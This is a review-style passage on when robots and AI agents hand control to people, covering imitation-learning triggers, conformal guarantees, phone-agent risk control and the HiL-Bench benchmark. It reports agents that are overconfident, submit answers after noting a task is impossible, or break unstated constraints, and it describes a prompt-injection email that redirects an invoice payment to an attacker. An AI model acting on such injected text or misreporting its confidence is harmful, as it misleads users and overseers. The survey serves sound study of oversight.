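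ThriftyDAgger did better in a second test, where an agent had to navigate rooms on a grid. It succeeded in 42% of runs, against 38% for EnsembleDAgger and 20% for HG-DAgger, whose expert had acted for only about 200 steps. AIM reached 63% with about 400 expert actions. The experts in both tests were neural networks, which react instantly and never tire, so the results are weak evidence of what a person would have experienced.

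Li and colleagues tested the methods on four tasks with a real robot arm, giving each method a fixed amount of human data per round. All methods started from the same pre-trained policy, which succeeded in 49% of runs on average. After two rounds, the average was 52.5% with ThriftyDAgger, 55% with Diff-DAgger and 64% with Reward-DAgger. Each average comes from only 20 runs per task. ThriftyDAgger was the best method on one task, moving bread from a toaster to a bowl, but its success rate on stacking fell from 65% to 55%.

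The timing of a takeover can affect how well a robot learns, even if the amount of data stays the same. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a simulated expert take over at six fixed points while a robot worked on a drawer task that required an unfamiliar grasp. They then trained a separate copy of the policy for each point, using the same number of expert actions. The policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when the expert had taken over at step 80. Their explanation is that an early takeover fills much of the data with things the robot can already do, while a late one starts after the robot has gone wrong and may miss the part it needs to learn. A long intervention can have the same problem as an early one if it continues past the difficult part.

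### Learned failure predictors

ThriftyDAgger's risk network learns one task at a time, whereas the detector in *SAFE* is meant to work on new tasks too. The *SAFE* detector uses a robot model's internal features and is trained on complete runs, each labelled only as a success or a failure. In one version, a small network scores every step between 0 and 1, and the running total is the trigger signal. Training pushes the total up in failed runs and down in successful ones. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

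*SAFE* measures how often a randomly chosen failed run receives a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, where guessing would give 50%. In simulation, the average was 81% on tasks from the training data and 78% on new tasks, 4 points above the best alternative. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, it was 87% on familiar tasks but only 64% on new ones. The paper suggests that failures in the real tasks had little in common. The detector therefore needs examples from the tasks the robot will do.

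In one simulated test, the detector flagged about 40% of failures immediately after the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the detector was probably picking up a difficult task or starting position instead of a mistake. This may be enough for a hand-back, since a person could do the whole job. But flagging this early would give poor training data if the robot could manage the first half alone.

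Labelling a whole run as failed also mislabels the steps that went right. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, SAFE's training treats the grasp as part of the failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of labels but trains with two different rules. The highest score in a failed run must exceed the highest score in a successful run, which lets the detector learn which moment signals failure without a label for that moment. Within a failed run, the average score must also be higher after the sharpest rise than before it. Training with both rules improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7 points over the strongest comparable detector, and alarms came close to when human annotators thought the failure began.

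ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate takes the robot's proposed action into account, but it reduces everything that might follow to a single number. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the result of the action more explicitly. One network learns from successful and failed runs to recognise danger in camera images. A second predicts what the first network's internal representation of the scene will be after the proposed action, and the monitor estimates the risk of both the current scene and the predicted one. This could give a warning before the robot knocks something over, whereas Reward-DAgger has to wait for progress to stall or fall.

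All these predictors need recorded failures, which become scarcer as the robot improves. They may also need retraining when the policy changes. In simulated tests, Li and colleagues collected 50 more runs after every round of training to retrain SAFE.

### Thresholds that follow performance

ThriftyDAgger asks for help at a fixed rate, so with perfect risk scores it would still ask in the riskiest 1% of states, even if the robot could handle all of them. Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025) criticise it in *ASkDAgger* because this rate doesn't depend on how well the robot performs. In their method, the user sets a target for recall, for the share of good plans that the robot carries out without asking, or for the combined success rate of the robot and teacher. The method then adjusts the threshold for asking to stay near that target.

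To do this, the algorithm has to learn whether each request was necessary. The robot therefore shows the teacher its plan, such as where it intends to grip an object, and the teacher either accepts it or demonstrates a better one. Each answer shows whether the robot's plan was right at a given level of uncertainty. The robot also asks at random times, because otherwise it would never learn how often its confident plans are wrong. Showing the plan first partly solves the problem that, once a person takes over, nobody can see what the robot would have done. The method suits decisions such as where to grasp or push, but a teacher can't approve every small movement of an arm.

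AIM trains its trigger signal to imitate a person's decision to step in. The target is +1 for a robot action that differs clearly from the expert's and −1 for the expert's own action, so scores fall as the robot learns to act like the expert. But AIM's threshold is still a quantile, set so that 5% of the robot's past states exceed it. If all scores fell equally, the threshold would fall with them and the robot would ask for help just as often. On a simple test road, AIM stopped asking after 4,000 steps, while ThriftyDAgger was still asking near the traffic cones. AIM's requests presumably stopped because the robot's new states scored lower than the old ones still in its records.

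TimelyDAgger adjusts its threshold based on what the expert does after taking over. If the expert first has to undo the robot's last movement, the request came too late, so the threshold falls. If the robot would have done nearly what the expert did, the request came too early, so the threshold rises. Zhao and colleagues found that this feedback improved the trained policy on both tasks where they tested it with equal amounts of data.

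These methods give up the predictable workload that ThriftyDAgger was designed to provide. For a given signal, a single threshold can meet a target for recall or for the number of calls for help, but generally not both. A robot that must catch 90% of its failures may need help every few minutes on a bad day, and a supervisor with other work may not be able to answer.

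## Conformal triggers and what they guarantee

A designer can choose how often an agent should end up with the right answer and let that determine how often it asks a human, instead of limiting the questions directly. Conformal prediction does this statistically, using a record of past errors to build a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

### From past errors to a question

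Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied conformal prediction to robots that follow written instructions. In their system, KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. The rest works as follows:

1. Collect past situations in which the right option is known.
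2. Give each one an error score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
3. Sort the N scores from low to high. For a target rate of 1 − ε, take the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. In a new situation, keep every option whose own score (1 minus its probability) is no higher than that.
5. If exactly one option is left, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person to choose.

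Suppose nine past situations gave scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.90, and the target is 80%. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the cutoff is the eighth score, 0.65, and the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. Someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.40. Both options stay in the set, so the robot asks. If the instruction had mentioned plastic, the probabilities might have been 0.90 and 0.04, and the robot would have gone ahead.

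The 80% comes from an argument about ranks. If the new situation comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the right option is in the set. The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the situations carries no information, but the model's probabilities don't need to be accurate.

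A poor model therefore still meets the target, but it asks for help more often. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo aimed for the right plan in 85% of cases and reached 87%, asking for help in 67%. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters over others, the success rate was still 87%, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases. A robot that asked every time would meet any target, so coverage alone doesn't measure whether the questions were worth asking. A fairer test compares how much help different methods need to reach the same success rate. A simpler rule, which keeps adding options until their probabilities reach a chosen total, needed help in 81% of cases to match KnowNo's 87% success rate.

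The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, because it sometimes chose the right step and then failed to carry it out. The guarantee assumes that the robot can execute every step, that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, and that the person always answers correctly.

The guarantee is also an average over the sets of past situations that a designer might collect. With 400 situations per set and a nominal rate of 85%, about one set in a hundred would leave the true rate at 81% or lower. Ren and colleagues correct for this by calibrating for a higher rate. By their formula, a designer who wants to be 99% sure of reaching 85% should calibrate for about 89%.

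Tasks with several steps need another correction. If each step's set had an independent 95% chance of containing the right option, all the sets in a 20-step task would contain it only 36% of the time. KnowNo treats a whole task as one case and gives it the error score of its worst step. The resulting threshold keeps the right option in the set at every step for the chosen share of tasks. On a real robot arm that sorted toy food, the target was 75% and the plans were right in 76% of runs, up from 41% without help. The robot asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of runs, so a person had to be available for almost every run.

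### Errors in the cases nobody checks

Coverage counts every case, including those where a person chose the answer. Suppose a robot with an 85% target receives 100 instructions, asks about 67 and handles 33 alone. The target allows 15 failures. If all 15 were among the 33, the robot would be wrong 45% of the time when it acted alone.

Anyone deciding whether to leave a robot unsupervised needs to know how often it errs when it acts without asking for help. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) controls the equivalent rate for language models, which is the error rate among the answers a model gives, excluding those it withholds. This requires a separate guarantee that is easy to get wrong. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that an earlier method for reporting ranges only in selected cases does not guarantee coverage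 in those cases.

### ConformalDAgger: updating the range during the task

KnowNo sets its threshold before deployment, so its guarantee can fail if people later want something different. ConformalDAgger, the method that Zhao and colleagues used to teach a robot arm to wipe away a line, updates its estimate of uncertainty as the robot works. A robot's action is a list of numbers, so the set of answers becomes a range around each number, from q below the robot's choice to q above it. Whenever the expert supplies an action, the method checks whether it falls inside the range and updates q:

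q_new = q + (γ/p)(err − α)

Here err is 1 if the expert's action was outside the range and 0 if it was inside. α is the target share of expert actions outside the range, γ is the step size, and p is the probability of seeing the expert's action at that moment. If the expert supplies no action, q stays the same.

If q = 0.05, γ = 0.02, p = 0.2 and α = 0.1, then γ/p = 0.1. In this case, q rises to 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.14 when the expert's action is outside the range and falls to 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04 when it is inside. Each increase is nine times as large as each decrease, so q stays level only if about one expert action in ten is outside the range.

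Dividing by p corrects for missing labels. With p = 0.2, the robot sees the expert's action at one step in five, so each one it sees counts five times. The average change per step is p × (γ/p)(err − α) = γ(err − α), the same as if the expert had answered every time. The division matters most when p varies, because situations in which the expert often steps in would otherwise dominate the estimate. But large corrections can overshoot. When Zhao and colleagues tested the update on Amazon's share price, with only 10% of prices revealed, dividing by p improved coverage when the update steps were small and produced much wider ranges when they were large.

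The robot asks for help when the range becomes too wide. With a limit of 0.20 on the full width, which is 2q, one surprising action in the example would widen the range from 0.10 to 0.28 and trigger a question. (The real method keeps separate upper and lower margins and combines the widths for all the numbers in an action.)

### What happened when the expert changed

In simulation, a robot learned to carry a cup to a goal, and after several rounds the expert began to prefer a different goal. The simulated expert also took control at random 20% of the time. Before the change, the expert was in control about 20% of the time with ConformalDAgger, so the robot was requesting almost no help. In the round where the goal changed, this rose to about 60%, compared with about 30% for EnsembleDAgger, which relies on disagreement between policies. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy was also closer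 to what the expert now wanted.

When the expert's goal changed, the share of expert actions outside the range peaked at 40% for ConformalDAgger and later settled at about 20%. For EnsembleDAgger, it peaked at 100% and settled at about 40%. If the target was 10%, as in the paper's other experiments, even ConformalDAgger settled at about twice the target. The methods performed similarly when the expert's goal stayed the same or when only the robot's starting position changed, so ConformalDAgger's advantage is specific to cases where the expert's goal changes.

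On the real wiping robot, ConformalDAgger again triggered more requests for help after the expert switched to a zigzag, and its retrained policy made a more distinct zigzag than the EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger policies did. However, the EnsembleDAgger baseline here drew three samples from one diffusion policy instead of training separate policies, so the comparison is weaker evidence about real ensembles. LazyDAgger's requests followed a similar pattern, but some runs had none.

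The robot could detect the change only because someone was already correcting it. If the range started narrow and nobody intervened, the robot would never see an expert action, so the range would never widen and the robot would never ask for help. The update also assumes that, in a given situation, the person is equally likely to step in whether or not the robot is wrong. The experiments ensured this by prompting the person at random. Real supervisors tend to step in when they see a mistake, so their corrections would over-represent errors and probably make the range too wide.

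Two newer papers study feedback that depends on the learner's choices. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the learner sees the right answer only when it asks instead of predicting, and the goal is to control both coverage and how often it asks. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), the learner always finds out whether its prediction set contained the right answer, but sees the answer only when the set contained it.

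### Long-run coverage and short tasks

ConformalDAgger's guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even if the expert keeps changing, but it covers only the average over a long run. With a constant step size γ and a constant p, the gap between the actual share of actions outside the range and the target is at most (B + γ/p)/(γT), where B is the largest possible error and T is the number of steps. This bound can only hold on average over which steps happen to receive labels, because q never changes in a run without labels.

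With the numbers from the example and B = 0.5, the bound is 30/T. After 100 steps, it allows the share outside to be from 0 to 40%, although the target is 10%. The bound takes 3,000 steps to guarantee a share within one percentage point of the target. ConformalDAgger also resets q at the start of every episode, so the steps from many short episodes don't add up to one long run. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots usually work for a limited time and rely on their experiments to show the method is useful.

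A robot could meet a 90% long-run coverage target and still miss the expert's action every time it grips something fragile, as long as it covers the expert's action at all other steps and gripping makes up no more than 10% of the total. Covering the expert's action doesn't guarantee safety either, because the range may also contain an action that breaks a cup, and the robot could choose that one.

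The guarantee also doesn't set how wide the range must be before the robot asks. Coverage determines how q changes, but Zhao and colleagues chose the width limit by hand, so that the robot would ask only occasionally before anything had changed. In simulation they used 0.06. At 0.03, the robot asked 70 to 80% of the time in the first round, while at 0.18 or 0.21 it might not ask at all and would depend on the person to step in.

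### A conformal limit on questions

*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) uses the same mathematics to control how often a learner asks an expert for labels. Its method, CRSAIL, measures the distance from a state to the fifth-nearest state the expert has already labelled. It sets a threshold at a quantile of the distances recorded while running the first policy. The learner completes each later episode alone, and the expert labels only the states beyond the threshold. Because nobody takes over during an episode, the method reduces labelling work in training but can't prevent an accident.

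ThriftyDAgger also uses a quantile, but recomputes it as the robot improves, so it keeps requesting labels at about the same rate. CRSAIL sets its threshold once and requests labels less often over time, because fewer new states are far from every state already labelled. On a simulated arm that pushes an object to a target, CRSAIL requested 28% as many labels as DAgger, compared with 54% for EnsembleDAgger and 65% for ThriftyDAgger. For balancing a double pendulum, CRSAIL requested 3% as many as DAgger, and the other two methods each requested about 10%. On a hopping robot, ThriftyDAgger requested fewer labels than CRSAIL (28% against 37%), but its policies performed slightly worse. The experts were trained programs, so these figures don't account for human mistakes and delays.

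The nominal query rate set through the conformal method predicted the workload poorly. In the pushing task, Firouzkouhi and colleagues set this rate to 93%, but the learner asked about only 28% of states over the whole of training. They describe the guarantee as an idealised reference because the policy keeps changing and neighbouring states in a run are related. A supervisor would still need a trial run to know how many questions to expect.

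### Failure alarms calibrated on success

Conformal methods can also set the threshold for a failure detector. *SAFE*, the detector that reads a robot model's internal features, varies its threshold during a run because scores often rise even when everything is going well. The threshold at each moment is the average score of successful runs plus a margin large enough that a new successful run has at most a chosen probability, α, of ever crossing it. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold to estimate when a failure begins.

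The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. It also doesn't show how likely an alarm is to be right, although *SAFE* says that crossing the threshold lets one "declare a failure with nominal confidence 1−α". The chance that an alarm is right also depends on how often the robot fails, and when failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if α is low.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* states that its guarantee applies only to successful runs, because guaranteeing a limit on missed failures would require examples of failure. It compares three ways of using successful runs to set the threshold. The figures are averages over nominal false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%.

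| Threshold | Formal limit on false alarms | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average score plus a margin** | Yes | 72% | 16% |
| **One constant value** | Yes | 59% | 13% |
| **Separate quantile at each moment** | No | 91% | 35% |

The two thresholds with a guarantee missed many more failures. They also exceeded their nominal limits, probably in part because the tests included altered scenes, and the guarantee covers only runs like those used for calibration. The experiments also used the same runs to train and calibrate one of the two detectors, which the strict guarantee doesn't allow. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) likewise treats its limit as approximate because it leaves out the small correction for a finite number of calibration runs.

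In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested how SAFE performs when conditions change. They recorded extra runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions, and used them for both training and calibration. On a real arm running the model π0, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.41 to 0.54. Most of the gain came from training, since adding the new runs to calibration alone raised the score only to 0.45. But most runs in this test failed, so flagging every run would have scored higher, at 0.73. With a second model, π0-FAST, using the new runs for both training and calibration gave a score of 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 for flagging every run. Designers can add runs that cover the changes they foresee, but Rajaprakash and colleagues don't claim that the altered runs are exchangeable with the original ones, so this doesn't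 restore the formal guarantee.

### Language agents and rare, dangerous actions

A phone agent doesn't choose from five listed options, and more than one action may be acceptable. Several recent methods therefore limit the rate of harm or error directly, using conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives an example for a model that either answers a question or abstains. With 300 calibration questions and a limit of 6.5%, the threshold may let through at most 18 wrong answers, since (18 + 1)/301 is 6.3%. The extra 1 is there in case the next answer is wrong.

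*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to agents that tap and type on a phone. One model scores the risk of each proposed action, and the system executes those below the threshold. A second model reviews the rest and chooses whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider, or stop. The budget limits harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions, including those the system holds back. If the system executed only half of the proposed actions under a 1% budget, up to 2% of the executed actions could be harmful. The paper, however, describes a 1% budget as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful.

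Feng and colleagues tested CORA on 150 tasks that involved harmful requests, misleading text on the screen or likely mistakes. CORA was much better than the other systems at recognising when to intervene. But its rate of harmful actions was 4.4%, compared with 3.6% for AutoGLM, a phone agent without this protection. Its rate of unnecessary interventions was 19% on these tasks and 0.4% on 150 harmless ones. On another benchmark, MobileRisk, CORA caught 76% of unsafe cases but also flagged 54% of safe ones. A threshold that rarely interrupts on one set of tasks may therefore interrupt often on another.

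An agent's steps also depend on one another, which weakens the case for treating them as exchangeable. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that early decisions affect which states the agent reaches later, and that whether a step was right may depend on how the task ends. Good calibration at each step therefore doesn't ensure good calibration over the whole task. Feng and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping related steps together when they split their data, but their basic guarantee still assumes exchangeability.

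A limit on the average error rate can also miss errors in the dangerous part of an action when that part is rare. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, consider an agent that pays an invoice after reading an email whose hidden text replaces the correct bank account with an attacker's. The call to the payment tool has several fields, and most are harmless. Destination fields, such as an account or a recipient, made up about 12% of fields in their data. If all the errors fell there, a 1% limit over all fields would allow an error rate of about 8% in destination fields (1%/0.12). In one benchmark, a method with a 10% overall limit kept errors to 2.9% of all fields but let through every destination field that an attacker had changed.

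The proposed remedy is a separate threshold for each kind of field. If a field's score exceeds its threshold, the system restores a trusted value, leaves the field out or escalates the decision. With a 1% limit, this method kept errors in destination fields at or below 0.3% across six language models, but the agents scored only 9 to 15% on the measure of useful work. The field scores were also computed with access to the attacker's text, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

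Separate thresholds need enough examples of each kind. Because of the extra 1 in the formula, n examples can't support a limit below 1/(n + 1), even if none of them went wrong, so a 1% limit takes at least 99 examples. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in each calibration set, and the lowest limit Rahman and colleagues could have certified for them averaged between 7% and 64%, depending on the model. They had to pool credentials with other high-risk fields, which brings back some of the averaging the method was meant to avoid.

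## When language agents stop to ask, and how they are trained to

A language agent can also decide for itself when to ask, by writing a question or calling a tool that reaches a person. Four kinds of signal can support that decision:

- Stated confidence: the agent writes down its chance of success, such as 70%.
- Token probabilities: a language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. If it spreads the probability over many tokens, it is unsure what to write.
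- Agreement between samples: the agent does the same task several times, and the system checks whether the answers match.
- Reasoning about what is missing: the agent compares what the task requires with what it knows or can look up, and asks for the rest.

A system can compare a confidence, a probability or a rate of agreement with a threshold. An agent that reasons about what is missing usually goes straight to asking a question, so there is no visible threshold, but the person can learn from the question what the agent needs.

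### Confidence during a long task

When a language agent does web research, its stated confidence predicts success well at the end of the task but poorly before then. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer hard questions by searching the web, with up to 80 tool calls per run. The models stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. At the last step, this confidence ranked successful runs above failed ones 85% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 60%, and none reached 70% even when the run was 90% complete. Combining the signals did not help. Comparing answers across runs requires several finished runs, so it can't give a warning midway.

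The likely reason is that agents often abandon a line of search. In one run, an agent searched for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches, then rose to 95% after it combined the clues and found the man. Its early doubt was about searches it later dropped. On one of the three benchmarks, agents changed direction an average of 8.5 times per run.

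The models were also far too confident. Halfway through a run, their average estimated chance of success was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Calling a person whenever confidence was below 80% at that point would have caught 62% of failures with a precision of 68%, compared with a precision of 62% if a person were called in every run.

A web search changes nothing, so a research agent can wait until the end of a task to check its confidence. In the same tests, restarting the task when the final confidence was low gave more right answers than pausing to reflect midway, for a similar number of steps. An agent that edits files or sends payments may already have done damage by then, but early confidence seems more useful in such work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, confidence halfway through ranked runs correctly 66 to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Li and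 colleagues suggest that lasting changes make it harder to switch to another approach, so early trouble more often leads to failure.

Coding agents did worse in another test. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to predict whether an agent running the same model would solve each of 100 software tasks. After reading the finished code, GPT-5.2 Codex predicted a 73% chance of success on average, but the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%. Their predictions ranked successes above failures only 51 to 58% of the time. When predicting, the models could read the code but not run it, whereas the agents in Terminal-Bench saw the output of each command, which may explain some of the difference.

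Kaddour and colleagues also collected predictions a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Calling a person whenever confidence dropped would therefore have interrupted both kinds of run.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made the predictions more realistic. In one case, a reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being right, but the fix failed. Another reviewer, told to find problems, noticed that a later function would drop the new field and put the chance at 25%. For GPT, the instruction lowered confidence equally for good and bad code, so rescaling its scores worked better. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered confidence more when the code was wrong, although with 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

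Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that the stated confidence of recent models is noticeably closer to their actual accuracy. But their ability to tell which tasks they will solve has not improved consistently, and on some tests it has got worse. A trigger for handing control back to a human depends more on that ability than on calibration. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) tries to improve confidence estimates by using the record of the whole run instead of only its final output.

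### HiL-Bench: noticing what is missing

The best agents now solve nearly 80% of a set of tasks that are almost impossible without asking a person. On 5 December 2026, the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and Grok 4.7 at 76.0%. The margins of error are above 4 points, so these three are effectively tied. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.0%.

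When the benchmark came out in April 2026, the best of the four models in its main experiments solved 24%. Part of the rise may come from changes in the testing, since some older models score much higher on the leaderboard than in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has 38.3% on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper. The leaderboard does not label its scores, but for other older models they are close to the paper's combined pass rate (GPT-5.4 has 9.7% on the leaderboard and 9% in the paper).

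*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) builds its 300 tasks from two existing benchmarks. Half are repairs or additions to real software, and half are questions the agent must answer by writing an SQL database query. Annotators put three to five gaps in each task by removing information, making it ambiguous or contradicting it. One question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without giving a time limit. Another asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south. Every gap has one exact answer, which the agent can't guess or look up. The researchers kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model usually passed it when given all the answers at the start.

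Agents discover many gaps only while working. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the SQL questions but not inspect the databases, it asked about only 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had full access. An agent that asked all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses a second language model that has a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets a gap, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers two gaps gets the answer to only one.

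The main measure of how well an agent asks is Ask-F1. Precision here is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that it asks about. The score is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and the agent finds four. If it asked five questions, precision, recall and Ask-F1 are all 80%. If it asked 50, recall is still 80%, but precision is 8% and Ask-F1 falls to about 15%. An agent can't score well by asking about everything, because Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and stays low if either is low.

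The table shows the results for the four original models. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three runs.

| | Solved with full information | Solved with ask_human | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL: GPT-5.3 Codex** | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| **SQL: GPT-5.4** | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| **SQL: Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
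| **SQL: Claude Opus 4.6** | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software: GPT-5.3 Codex** | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| **Software: GPT-5.4** | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| **Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| **Software: Claude Opus 4.6** | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models lack judgement about when to ask, since they could do most of the tasks once they had the information. That seems right, but the fall in pass rates looks steeper because tasks have several gaps and an agent must find all of them to pass. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps in an SQL task, it would find all four in 14% of runs. It would do so at least once in three runs 36% of the time, which is close to its actual result of 39.3%. With one gap per task, the same skill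 would have produced a much smaller fall.

### How each model family failed

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models failed in much the same ways whether or not they had someone to ask. They rarely detected that anything was missing, and asked between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task, although the average task had almost four gaps. Most of their reasoning errors in SQL came from a wrong assumption they never questioned. For example, when asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" without saying so and searched for any badge.

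Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more problems than the other models but often didn't act on them. It explored at length, using two to five times as many tokens, but in many failed SQL runs it never executed the decisive query. Sometimes it wrote that the task was impossible and submitted an answer anyway. It had noticed that something was wrong in 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as pursuing the wrong objective, and still in 40% when it could ask. Each percentage comes from only 20 runs.

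Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions in SQL tasks, 6.6 on average, but many were too broad. When it failed without access to a person, it had often stalled before making the necessary tool call, whereas with access it usually made the call but got the details wrong. In software tasks, being able to ask did not reduce stalling in the same way.

The researchers describe these patterns as stable properties of each model family, but their table gives some reason to doubt this. Claude had the best Ask-F1 of the four models in SQL and the worst in software.

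### The software around the model

Whether an agent asks also depends on its harness, the program that assembles a model's instructions, runs its tools and returns the results. In a follow-up, *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave HiL-Bench tasks to commercial coding agents. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% and Claude Code running Opus 4.7 solved 3%. In the original paper's harness, the same models had solved 29% and 27%, respectively, though perhaps not on the same set of tasks. Some of the commercial harnesses strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent moves from planning to implementation.

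The researchers then wrote instructions to encourage questions. In the version that worked best for Codex, they told it that it must ask, would fail if it did not, and should not infer answers from existing code. Codex's questions per run rose from 0.5 to 4.7, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 7% to 53%. Claude Code responded much less to the same wording and solved at most 15% of tasks with any version. It gained more from the ban on inferring answers than from being told to ask. A company that copies an instruction from one agent to another may therefore get a very different rate of questions.

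These instructions were also safe only because every HiL-Bench task has gaps. If a user's request is already complete, an agent that expects to fail unless it asks will ask unnecessary questions.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the harness's influence more systematically in *AM-Bench*. They took 48 tasks, made the goal, context or constraints ambiguous or removed them, and ran five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models.

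Unclear goals reduced the share of finished tasks by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask and the test provided no answers. Unclear constraints reduced it by only 2 points, but they reduced the share of runs that met the intended constraints by 73 points. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average result when it had full information. By this estimate, answers would have let agents finish many of the tasks they had left unfinished but prevented few of the constraint violations.

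An agent has a reason to notice a missing goal, because it can't finish the task without one, but it can finish without knowing about a prohibition. Some of these agents broke rules that nobody had told them, so the violations don't all show bad judgement. But they resemble the deleted branches in Anthropic's incident log, where the agent met no difficulty that might have made it stop. Training agents to ask when they are stuck won't prevent such violations.

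### Thresholds that nobody set

An agent that decides in words whether to ask still behaves as if it had a threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured this implicit threshold in eight models from four families. In the four main tasks, the model predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had rated a comment as toxic, or which of two films a viewer preferred. The prompt usually included a hint about how predictable the case was, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person.

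All the models escalated less when the hint implied higher accuracy, but their escalation rates differed widely. The researchers fitted a line to each model's results to find the implied accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, so by the fitted line they would escalate more than half the time even if the hint implied certainty. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold.

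If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. By that standard, GPT-5-mini would fail to escalate many predictions that it should, and GPT-5-nano would escalate many unnecessarily.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated the same share of cases without a hint as it did when the hint implied 85% accuracy, they put its self-estimate at 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it ranged from 38 points too low on some loan cases to 27 points too high on some comments. The method is indirect because it assumes that a model treats its own confidence like an accuracy figure in the prompt.

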